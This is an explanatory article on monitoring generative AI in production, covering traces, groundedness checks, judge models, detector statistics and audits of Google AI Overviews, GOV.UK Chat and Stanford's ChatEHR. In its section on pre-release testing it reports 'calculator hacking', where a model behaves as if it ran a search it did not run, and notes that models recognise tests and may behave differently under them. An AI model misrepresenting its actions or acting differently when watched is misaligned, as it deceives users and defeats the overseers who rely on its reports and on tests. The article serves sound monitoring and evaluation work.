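# Monitoring generative AI in production: groundedness, usage, user feedback and content safety

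## What there is to observe in a live generative system

A software system is "in production" once real users, rather than only testers, are using it. Production monitoring means measuring the system during that use. The operator of a generative AI system, which writes text or makes images on request, records what people ask and what they get back. The operator uses these records to find out whether the sources behind an answer support it, what people use the system for, whether they are satisfied, and whether the system produces harmful material or helps someone do harm.

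Watching live software is an old habit, but generative systems have stretched it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, surveyed the newer practice for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the result in March as AI 800-4. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in the spring of 2025: one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 invited outsiders and a large one with 157 attendees. About 200 of the experts they heard came from outside government. From all this they drew six categories of monitoring:

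- functionality (does the system still work as intended?)
- operations (is the service consistent across its infrastructure?)
- human factors (is the output good, and is the system transparent to people?)
- security (can it withstand attack and misuse?)
- compliance (does it follow the rules that apply to it?)
- large-scale impacts (does it promote human flourishing?)

Groundedness falls mostly under functionality, while usage and satisfaction fall mostly under human factors and harm mostly under security. These categories overlap.

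The study's main finding is that little is settled. Validated methods, best practices and shared terms are "nascent", and one workshop attendee complained that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The study collects expert opinion and does not measure how well anyone's monitoring works. Workshop attendees discussed human factors more than the reviewed papers did, while the papers gave more attention to security. The study interprets this difference as a possible sign that researchers have neglected human factors.

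### Why tests before release are not enough

Even a thoroughly tested system needs monitoring, partly because the same question does not always get the same answer. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and normally picks each one at random from the probable candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so the output should never vary.

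In practice, a model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs at that setting, and its *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation mainly to server load. A server processes requests in batches whose size changes with traffic, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. In models that reason at length before answering, a small rounding difference early on can grow into a different line of reasoning and affect accuracy, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for cultural values, cites the lab's result and notes that hosted models come with no guarantee of repeatable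 output.

Much of this variation is only wording. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs when exactly the same input was repeated at temperature zero, but the outputs had an average word overlap of 0.89, where 1 means identical. Small changes to the input raised the share of distinct outputs to 57%. A tester who tries a question once, in one wording, therefore sees only one of the answers the system could give.

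Some of the variation matters a great deal. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use any other source. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

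The same experiment shows a large gap between test use and real use. Given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5%, worse than the control group. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Performance on exam questions did not predict how users would do. On several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on matching questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients were not much better predictors. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old now, so these percentages should not be applied to current ones. But a worried person's message often lacks the facts that an exam question would supply.

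Developers try to forecast live behaviour before release, and OpenAI has checked the accuracy of its forecasts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared two methods across the company's GPT-5 series. One used difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other replayed real conversations from the previous model's deployment up to a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. In the 13 cases where the live rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12, while the difficult prompts did so in 7, which is about the rate expected by chance.

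Even replay greatly underestimated the rate of a fault in one case, "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the replay and live environments, which they expect to fix.

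Another weakness of conventional tests is that models can recognise them. When asked to sort transcripts into tests and real traffic, GPT-5.2 labelled about 99% or more of the conventional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones. A model that can tell the difference may behave differently when tested, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it seems.

Replay still cannot replace monitoring. It needs recent live conversations to start from, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) limits its experiments to behaviours that occur at least once in 200,000 messages. Rates also change after release. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the median misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and its successor, although changes to the models' standing instructions during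 that period complicate the comparison. Engineers call it drift when the inputs, the model or the users change over time and earlier measurements stop being reliable.

### The missing right answer

A bank that uses a model to predict loan defaults can count the model's errors after a year or two, once it knows whether each borrower has repaid. Collecting those outcomes may cost money.

Many different summaries of a forty-page contract would be acceptable, with different emphases and omissions, and no later event shows which was right. The same is true of replies to an anxious customer.

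Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, heard about this problem from 20 teams that run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. Coding agents were a rare exception, because code either compiles and passes its tests or fails. A team whose agent handled insurance approvals learned of errors only through later consequences such as financial losses or delays for patients. Fifteen of the teams had no set of tasks with expected outputs to test against. They relied on user feedback, live monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions and the team compares the results.

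### One request and its trace

A company assistant might answer staff questions from the company's own documents using retrieval-augmented generation, in which the application fetches relevant passages and a language model answers from them. When an employee types, "Can I carry unused leave into next year?", the stored record of what happens to that request is called a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an open standard still in development, lists most of the fields a trace can hold.

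The application attaches a conversation ID to the message and sends a query to its document store. The store returns, say, three passages, each with an ID and a relevance score. The application combines its standing instructions, the passages and the question into a prompt and sends it to a model. The trace records both the model requested and the model that replied, since a general name like "gpt-4" can refer to a particular dated version. It also records the temperature, the number of tokens in and out, the reason the model stopped generating, and any error. If the model calls a tool, perhaps to look up how many days this employee has left, the trace can include the arguments and the result. The model's answer then gets its own ID. The operator can add the result of a safety filter and, later, what the employee did next.

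| Item in the trace | Questions it helps to answer | What an operator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Usage, satisfaction, safety | The topic; a repeat of the question, which suggests the first answer failed; a harmful request |
| Search query and retrieved passages | Support in sources | Whether the right passage reached the model at all |
| Tool calls and results | Support in sources, safety | Whether the figure in the answer matches the lookup; whether the system took an action it shouldn't have |
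| The answer | Support in sources, satisfaction, safety | What the system told the user |
| Model version and standing instructions | All four | Whether a change in any score coincides with a change to the system |
| Token counts, timings, errors | Usage, satisfaction | Volume and cost; slow, broken or cut-off answers |
| Filter verdicts | Safety | What the filter stopped and what it let through |
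| Ratings, edits, retries, departures | Satisfaction | Signs that the answer did or didn't help |

An operator can easily end up without the most useful rows, because OpenTelemetry advises against recording instructions, prompts or outputs by default. The text is bulky and often sensitive. For live systems with heavy traffic or private data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, under its own access controls, with a reference in the trace. This caution is reasonable, because 69% of the deployed agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues retrieve confidential data. But an operator who keeps the default can see how many questions came in and how long people waited, and can't tell from the trace whether the answers were any good.

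A smaller problem is that, under the standard, the retrieval record should include each document's ID and score, but its text is optional. If the text isn't saved and the personnel office edits the leave policy next week, anyone who later checks the answer will compare it with wording the model never received.

### Four ways to score an answer

Suppose the assistant replies that the employee can carry over five days, until the end of March. Groundedness is how well the retrieved passages support those claims. If the document store returned last year's policy, the answer can be fully grounded but wrong.

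The most direct way to score the reply is to compare it with a reference answer that somebody in the personnel office has written. But most live questions have no reference answer, and a good reply can still score badly if it is worded differently. Reference answers therefore suit a fixed set of questions that the operator puts to the system at intervals. These sets take a lot of work to build, and some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had spent months collecting and labelling data.

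Human raters can handle unexpected questions and wording. Human rating was the most common method in Pan and colleagues' survey, where 74% of the deployed systems relied on it, though only 31 respondents answered that question. But experts are slow and costly, and may not keep up with a system that answers all day. There are more users than experts, and they can give explicit feedback, which is what they deliberately say about an answer through a thumbs-up, a rating or a complaint. This feedback costs the operator almost nothing, but the people who give it are not typical users. One attendee at the NIST workshops expected pop-up surveys to get either no responses or responses only from unhappy users.

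A judge model is a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria. In the same survey, 52% of systems used one. Microsoft's *Model monitoring for generative AI applications (preview)* describes a commercial tool that uses a GPT model to score groundedness, relevance to the question, coherence, fluency, and similarity to a reference answer. Scoring fluency requires only the prompt and the answer from the trace, while groundedness also requires the retrieved text and similarity requires the reference answer. An answer passes with a score of at least 3 out of 5. The operator can't change that threshold, but can set the share of answers that must pass to avoid an alert.

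Judges can score a great many answers, but they make mistakes, even when they score an answer claim by claim. In *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, You, Cai and colleagues (2026) list built-in biases, shallow reasoning in a single pass, and the inability to check a verdict against the world. The last of these matters most in the leave example. An ordinary judge scores from a fixed packet of material and cannot fetch decisive evidence that the packet lacks (*Agent-as-a-Judge*, 2026), so a judge that has only last year's policy will pass last year's answer. Newer judges can search and use tools, which helps, but *Agent-as-a-Judge* reports uneven gains on benchmarks of human preference.

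The remaining method is to observe what users do after receiving an answer, such as copying it, editing it, asking again or leaving, without analysing the answer's text. This implicit feedback is a behavioural proxy for quality. It covers everyone, including the many who never press a feedback button, but it is ambiguous. An employee who closes the window may have the answer or may have given up and phoned a colleague, and Rao and colleagues note that usage logs cannot show what a user intended. Workshop attendees also raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a target. For example, a team that rewards fewer repeat questions may end up with an assistant that sounds more conclusive rather than one that gives better answers.

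No method is good enough alone, and practitioners seem to know it. Every team in Pan and colleagues' interviews that used a judge model paired it with human review. This pairing works only if each score can be matched to the right request. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines a record for this, with the metric's name, the score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", an explanation, and the ID of the answer.

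### Before the user sees the answer, or afterwards

An operator can score an answer before the user sees it or afterwards. Only the earlier check can block a bad answer, but it delays every answer, so in a chat window it has to be quick. It can also draw only on the conversation so far. This check often uses a safety classifier, a model that labels whether a prompt or output breaks a content policy.

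People can also check outputs where the work allows. In one of Pan and colleagues' cases, an agent recommends fixes for a live computer system and engineers decide whether to carry them out. Two-thirds of the systems in their survey could take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for checks that would be too slow for a chatbot's users.

A later check can take longer, cover the whole conversation, including the user's reaction, and use a stronger judge or an expert. But it can't undo the answer, and because it usually covers only a sample, it can miss rare faults altogether. At the live rate of calculator hacking, 35.2 per 100,000 turns, a reviewer needs a random sample of about 8,500 turns for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. At the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000, the reviewer needs about 176,000 turns.

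Some teams use both a judge and human experts. In at least two of the cases that Pan and colleagues describe, the judge rates its confidence in each response, and experts review the doubtful ones along with a random sample of the confident ones. The random sample is easy to skip, but without it nobody would find out when the judge is confident and wrong.

### Reading a detector's numbers

Judges and classifiers both act as detectors, flagging some cases and not others. Four numbers describe how well they perform. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 conversations, 100 are harmful and a detector flags 1,089.

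| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all conversations that are harmful, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, here 90 of 1,089, or about 8%.

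So a detector that catches nine in ten and wrongly flags one in a hundred still produces alarms that are mostly false. The reason is the low prevalence. With prevalence *p*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If 1% of the conversations were harmful instead of 0.1%, the same detector would have a precision of about 48%. Precision measured on a test set in which half the items are harmful is therefore a poor estimate of precision on live traffic. The operator can raise the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a conversation. This usually reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more harmful conversations.

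Counting alarms is also a poor way to estimate prevalence. In the table, the detector flags 1.09% of conversations, nearly eleven times the true share. An operator who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this, since prevalence equals (share flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*), which here gives 0.1%. But the result is sensitive to small errors in those rates. If the operator assumes a false positive rate of 0.9% when it is really 1%, the estimate doubles to 0.2%.

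The same caution applies to the very low rates that OpenAI reports. Even a grader with a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly flag ten turns per 100,000, several times the 1.7 per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues forecast for calculator hacking. They validated their automated graders beforehand but say the graders may still be imperfect. Comparisons over time with the same grader are safer than the absolute figures, provided its error rates hold steady.

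Recall is the hardest of the four to measure in production, because the missed cases are among the conversations that nobody flagged. In the table, ten of the 98,911 unflagged conversations are missed cases. An operator sampling these conversations at random would have to read nearly 10,000, on average, for each missed case.

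## Google's AI Overviews and whether their sources support them

The operator of an AI system can read its traces, but an outsider sees only the answers and the sources they cite. These are enough for a rough check of groundedness, which two groups have tried on Google's AI Overviews. An AI Overview is an answer that a version of Google's Gemini model writes from retrieved web pages. Google puts it at the top of the search results, with links to pages that should support it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) quotes a 2025 Google figure that more than 2 billion people see these answers.

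The New York Times asked Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, to test the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of hard factual questions with known answers. The Times article, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that 85% of the answers were correct in October and 91% in February. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the cited pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

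Multiplying these figures gives about 54% of overviews both correct and fully supported in October, and about 40% in February. Oumi's own figure for February is 39%. Google's answers became more accurate over this period, but fewer of them could be confirmed from their own links.

Oumi automated the whole process. Its software ran each search in a browser, took a screenshot of the overview, turned the image into text and downloaded the cited pages. GPT-5 then judged whether the overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the cited text supported each of its sentences.

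### Google's objections

Google said that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". It prefers a version with about a quarter of the questions, which its own staff have fact-checked. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about 3% of each other. That is a fair answer to the complaint about errors. The complaint also has little bearing on the groundedness result, because a checker can compare an overview with its links without the answer key.

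The complaint about unrealistic questions is stronger. It matters most for the estimate, which the Miami Herald article attributes to Oumi, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. A 9% error rate on 5 trillion searches a year gives about 51 million wrong answers an hour if every search produces an overview. But when Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, only 13.7% produced one. At that rate the estimate falls to about 7 million an hour, and it still relies on an error rate measured on deliberately hard questions rather than ordinary searches.

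Xu and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were true, but they did check whether the cited pages supported them. The pages failed to support 11% of the 98,020 claims in the overviews, well below Oumi's figure of about 33% for February. The two groups used different questions and accepted different evidence. A citation in an overview often points to a particular fragment of a page. Oumi compared the overview with those fragments alone and left out any overview whose citations weren't all of this kind. Xu and colleagues used the full text of the cited pages, so a claim supported only elsewhere on the page would fail Oumi's test and pass theirs. Oumi acknowledges that Gemini may have used text outside the fragments, so its figure is better evidence of how easily a reader can confirm an answer than of how often Gemini made something up.

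### True answers and supported answers

An answer can be grounded but false, as with last year's leave policy, or true but unsupported. The examples below come from the two audits and the Times's reporting.

| | The cited pages support it | The cited pages do not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. A cited article reports exactly this. | A current temperature, correct when Google gave it. The cited weather page showed a different figure by the time of the check. |
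| **False** | A BBC podcaster is a leading hot-dog eater among technology journalists. The source is a joke blog post that he wrote about a made-up contest. | There is no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The linked site lists him as a member. |

The hot-dog answer would pass a groundedness check because the overview repeated its source faithfully, and only someone who checked the source itself would catch the error. The temperature would fail, although it misled nobody, because Google took it from a live weather feed and Xu and colleagues could compare it only with a page they had downloaded hours or days later. Fewer than half the claims in their climate category passed, mostly for this reason.

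### Why accuracy can rise while support falls

A model that answers from retrieved pages can also use what it learned in training. The Miami Herald article reports that in Google's own tests, Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time without search. It can therefore often supply a fact that the retrieved pages lack. If a newer model has learned more facts in training, it will give more correct answers that its links don't support.

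Adding a few sentences of background can also make a model look less grounded, even if each claim is just as likely to be supported. Oumi judged correctness only on the question asked, but it called an overview fully supported only if every claim in it passed. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an overview with five claims has a 77% chance of passing, and one with ten has a 60% chance.

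Neither explanation has been tested on the overviews. Oumi suggests that the cause may be related to reports of more hallucination in models that reason before answering. Some evidence indicates that newer models are no better at keeping to a text they are given. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 ranking by the company Vectara, in which models summarise a document and a checker looks for unsupported statements. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had 5.6%.

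An operator who tells a model to use only the retrieved pages should get answers that are better supported by those pages, but the model will then repeat a bad page's mistakes, including ones it could have corrected using what it learned in training.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A groundedness checker first splits the answer into claims that each state one fact and make sense on their own. It then looks for the passage relevant to each claim and decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Finally, it combines the verdicts into a score.

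Suppose the assistant gave a longer version of the earlier answer about unused leave: "You can carry over up to five days, which you must use by 31 March. Your manager has to approve the request, which you send by email." It had retrieved this passage: "Staff may carry over up to five days of unused leave. These days expire on 31 March. Submit requests through the personnel system."

| Claim | Relevant passage | Verdict |
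|---|---|---|
| Staff can carry over up to five days | "up to five days of unused leave" | Supported |
| Staff must use these days by 31 March | "These days expire on 31 March" | Supported |
| A manager has to approve the request | None | Silent |
| Staff send the request by email | "Submit requests through the personnel system" | Contradicted |

Two of the four claims have support, so the answer scores 50%. If the operator counts only contradictions as failures, the answer scores 75%. If one unsupported claim is enough to fail an answer, it fails. The score also depends on how the checker splits the answer into claims. A checker that treated "staff can carry over leave" and "the limit is five days" as separate claims would find support for three out of five, or 60%. Scores from two checkers are therefore hard to compare unless both split and count claims in the same way.

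Xu and colleagues followed this procedure in their audit, with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast as the judge, and checked each stage by hand. In 100 overviews, two annotators found that splitting had produced only 24 faulty claims out of 1,379 but had missed 273 facts, which the judge therefore never scored. For example, the 13 claims extracted from an overview about the 2026 NFL Draft omitted the fact that ESPN would broadcast the event.

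Finding the passage was a bigger problem for them, because their software could not read social media and video pages. About 60% of the claims it marked as contradicted or missing came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all these claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11% to about 5.3%. That assumption is generous, so 5.3% is a reasonable lower limit for the unsupported share after allowing for this source of error.

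It can be hard to judge whether a source supports a claim, even after reading it. Google's overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, though the museum opened in May 1986. One of the three cited pages, from Wikipedia, included both years. Xu and colleagues labeled a claim "ambiguous" when its cited sources disagreed and counted it as unsupported, while a more lenient checker might accept the claim because "1987" appears on the page. But they also counted "vague" support as support, as when an overview gave an end time for the 2026 Oscars and the nearest evidence was the end time for 2025. Counting these vague cases as unsupported would raise the unsupported share to 15.4%.

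The failure rate also depends on whether claims or overviews are counted. Only 11% of claims lacked support, but 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. The median overview had 12 claims. If unsupported claims were spread at random, only about a quarter of overviews that long would have none. In fact, 42% of all overviews had none, so unsupported claims probably cluster in certain overviews. If so, a reviewer can find many of them by looking for the kinds of question that tend to produce them.

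### How accurate the checkers are

The usual test for groundedness checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they catch. Guessing scores 50%. In November 2026 the best systems scored about 79.5%, according to Hobbs and Hinson, whose company makes one of them. A checker that is cheap to run can score nearly as high. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports 78.1% for a model with only a billion parameters.

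Results vary widely around these averages. Hobbs and Hinson's system scored 91% on one dataset and 60% on another. When they ran two commercial models alone, each accepted about 89% of the supported claims but caught only about 67% of the unsupported ones. Some of the apparent errors come from flaws in the test, since *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found 117 mislabelled examples and 159 ambiguous ones in fact-checking benchmarks. Still, a checker that misses a third of unsupported claims is a weak safeguard on its own.

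Wrongly rejected claims do the most damage to all-or-nothing scores such as the 56% in the Oumi audit. If an overview has ten claims, all supported, a checker that wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims would fail the overview about 26% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. A checker that wrongly rejects 11% would fail it about 69% of the time. Oumi checked its judge by hand on 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. This is reassuring, but the sample is small for a result so sensitive to the error rate. The audit used a newer version of the checker than the public 2025 one, which had a macro F1 score (another average of performance on the two classes) of 77.2%, according to Oumi's page for the model.

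### Correcting for a judge's errors

The prevalence correction from the previous section also works for a groundedness judge. Suppose the judge catches a share *s* of unsupported answers (its recall) and passes a share *t* of supported ones, so that its false positive rate is 1 − *t*. If the true unsupported share is *u*, the judge's flags consist of the unsupported answers it catches, *us*, and the supported answers it wrongly flags, (1 − *u*)(1 − *t*). The flagged share *q* is the sum of these, and solving for *u* gives

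*u* = (*q* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1).

If a judge flags 12% of answers, with *s* = 0.80 and *t* = 0.95, the true share of unsupported answers is 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. In 1,000 answers, about 93 would be unsupported, and the judge would catch 75 of them. It would also flag 45 of the 907 supported answers, for 120 flags in total.

The values of *s* and *t* come from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. The judge flags a share *s* of the answers that people call unsupported and passes a share *t* of those that people call supported. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method with GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. People labelled 164 pairs. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used these rates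 to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs.

Sampling by the human label is important when estimating these rates. Xu and colleagues had people review 20 of their judge's verdicts of each type, and people agreed with 98 of the 100. That shows how often a verdict is right once the judge has given it. It gives little information about how many unsupported claims the judge accepted, because the sample included only 40 claims that it had accepted.

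A small calibration set leaves the corrected figure uncertain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In the example above, with 10,000 judged answers and a calibration set of 100 supported and 100 unsupported ones, a simplified version of the paper's formula gives 9.3% plus or minus 5.3 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from *t*, because most answers are supported. The paper recommends labelling a small pilot set first and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labelling between supported and unsupported answers. Here the calibration set would have about 168 supported answers and 32 unsupported ones, which would narrow the margin to about 4.4 points.

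If people had labelled 200 random answers and ignored the judge, the margin would have been about 4.0 points, so the judge adds nothing to a single estimate in this case. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers. On an easier benchmark, a judge did improve on human labels alone. The correction is worthwhile when an operator can reuse one calibration set for many estimates, such as a weekly figure for each topic.

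Reusing the set is safe only while *s* and *t* stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of unsupported answers changes from week to week. But the judge's error rates may change when a new model makes subtler mistakes or users turn to a different subject. Scores vary widely across the LLM-AggreFact datasets, which suggests that this is a real danger.

The formula can also give a negative estimate, which is impossible, when the judge flags a smaller share of answers than its false positive rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out for medical tests. This usually means that *t* is wrong or the sample is too small. As *s* + *t* approaches 1, the judge flags supported and unsupported answers at nearly the same rate, and the formula divides by a number close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*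 (2026) warns that this makes the estimate unstable.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a complete failure of this kind in a system that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, its automatic quality gate flagged none, while people found 23 defects. With *q* = 0, *s* = 0 and *t* = 1, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so calibration cannot produce an estimate. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the underlying judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate never used these notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

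### What an operator can check with its own traffic

The operator of a chatbot can check much more than an outsider can, as GOV.UK Chat shows. This chatbot answers questions from guidance on the UK government's website. Oumi had to assume what text Gemini had received, whereas the Government Digital Service controls which passages reach its model. The service keeps questions, answers and details of the model's responses for 12 months, according to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record from the science and technology department. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) treats groundedness and factual accuracy as separate criteria: an answer should follow the retrieved passages, and its facts should also agree with GOV.UK. The second check can catch an answer that faithfully repeats the wrong page, but not a mistake in the guidance itself. Judge models score answers to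 test questions, experts read real conversations, and live monitoring flags possible problems for people to review. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. In the larger of two pilots, with 10,136 users, staff scored 1,084 questions and answers by hand. They scored strictly, so an answer that covered only part of a question could count as inaccurate. The team also found that the chatbot answered 88% of questions within its scope. But neither Government Digital Service account gives a groundedness score or the judges' error rates, so an outsider can't tell how much of the 10% inaccuracy comes from unsupported claims and how much from incomplete answers.

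## ChatEHR and the checking of clinical summaries

Stanford Medicine, a hospital group in California, runs a chatbot that uses a patient's electronic health record (EHR) to answer clinicians' questions about that patient. Like the Government Digital Service, Stanford controls what text its model receives. It has also published an estimate of how many unsupported claims the chatbot makes in live use.

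*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes the launch of ChatEHR. After a pilot with 150 users, Stanford opened it in September 2025 to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians, who first had to watch a training video. In roughly three months, 1,075 people completed the training, and the study reports over 23,000 sessions among them. An appendix lists 16,427 conversations and 23,633 replies over much the same period, so the 23,000 figure may be a count of replies rather than sessions. By July 2026, ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*.

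Users can ask anything, so the team first had to find out what they were asking. GPT-4.1 rewrote each query as a short task description, and software grouped similar descriptions. The most common task was writing summaries, at 30.3% of queries, followed by looking something up in the record, such as whether a patient had recently had chemotherapy, at 27.6%. These shares are approximate, because two clinicians who checked the labels on 100 queries agreed with 73.5% of them on average.

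Stanford also runs seven automations, each of which applies a fixed prompt to a fixed task, such as finding patients who may be suitable for hospice care. Clinicians can prepare reference answers for these tasks, but not for the summaries that users request in the chat window.

To estimate the error rate, Shah and colleagues took a 10% sample of conversations, containing 719 summaries. Software cut each summary into overlapping pieces of 500 characters and, for each piece, fetched up to 200 of the most similar passages in the patient's record. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether those passages supported every clinically relevant fact in the piece. It then sorted the failures into hallucinations, which have no basis in the record, and inaccuracies, which contradict it. The average summary had 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies, and about half of the summaries had at most one error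 of either kind. The pilot's figures were similar, and a manual review during the pilot found that the errors were mostly muddled sequences of events, wrong numbers, actions credited to the wrong person and mistaken inferences about the care plan.

The study gives no error rates for the judge, so nobody can correct these counts in the way the previous section described. They may be too high, because the judge would label a true fact a hallucination if the supporting passage was not among the 200 it received. They may also be too low, because the judge wrote only one or two sentences about each failed piece and then counted errors from those sentences alone, so a piece with four errors might count as having two. A bigger limitation is that the method starts from the summary, so it cannot find anything the summary left out.

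### Four ways a summary can fail

The assistant that answered a question about unused leave had one question to settle. A clinical summary has to pick out the few facts that matter from hundreds, so it can also fail by choosing badly. Take this fictional record:

> Ruth Hale, 71, came in with pneumonia and had five days of intravenous antibiotics. Her doctors stopped her blood thinner because of a bleeding ulcer, and she must not restart it before her clinic visit on 20 May. A chest scan showed a small lump in her left lung, which needs a second scan in three months. She takes cetirizine for hay fever.

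Suppose a model summarises it like this:

> Ruth Hale, 71, takes cetirizine for hay fever. She came in with pneumonia and had ten days of intravenous antibiotics. A physiotherapist will visit her at home. Because of a bleeding ulcer, she must not restart her blood thinner before her clinic visit on 20 May.

| Error | Example in this summary | Would a check of each claim reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
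| Invention | The physiotherapist's visit, which is not in the record | Yes |
| Distortion | Ten days of antibiotics instead of five | Yes |
| Omission | The lump in the lung and the second scan | No |
| Misplaced emphasis | Hay fever comes first and the blood thinner last | No |

A checker that splits this summary into seven claims would find support for five. Correcting the other two would raise the score to 100%, but Ruth's family doctor still wouldn't know about the lump. Deleting everything after the first sentence would also raise the score to 100%.

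Clinicians seem to find missing information in AI summaries more often than invented information. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians tried the summaries built into Epic, a widely used record system. Their comments on 147 summaries included 46 about missing information and five about hallucinated or wrong information. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant. Another described a heart valve problem as moderate when it was severe according to the cardiology note, and a third included irrelevant conditions, bunions and chicken pox, for a patient who needed a colonoscopy. The tool used the original GPT-4 from 2023, which could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, so these counts are a poor guide to current models. Physicians reported a similar pattern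 for MedAgentBrief, a Stanford tool that drafts discharge summaries. In feedback on 100 of its summaries, they reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2% (Stanford University, 2026).

One of the MedAgentBrief summaries correctly reported that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but omitted that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and that the oral antibiotics were a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. The omission made it sound as if treatment was continuing. One physician thought this was likely to cause moderate harm, while independent reviewers saw no risk.

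### Finding what is missing

To find an omission, a checker must start from the record and decide which facts belong in the summary. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make this decision, using summaries that clinicians had written before language models were common. GPT-5-mini labeled each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions by whether the clinician's summary reflected it, and a smaller model learned to predict these labels. For a new admission, the smaller model picks the 100 sentences that a clinician would be most likely to cover, and a language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one. Any sentence missing from the summary is a suspected omission.

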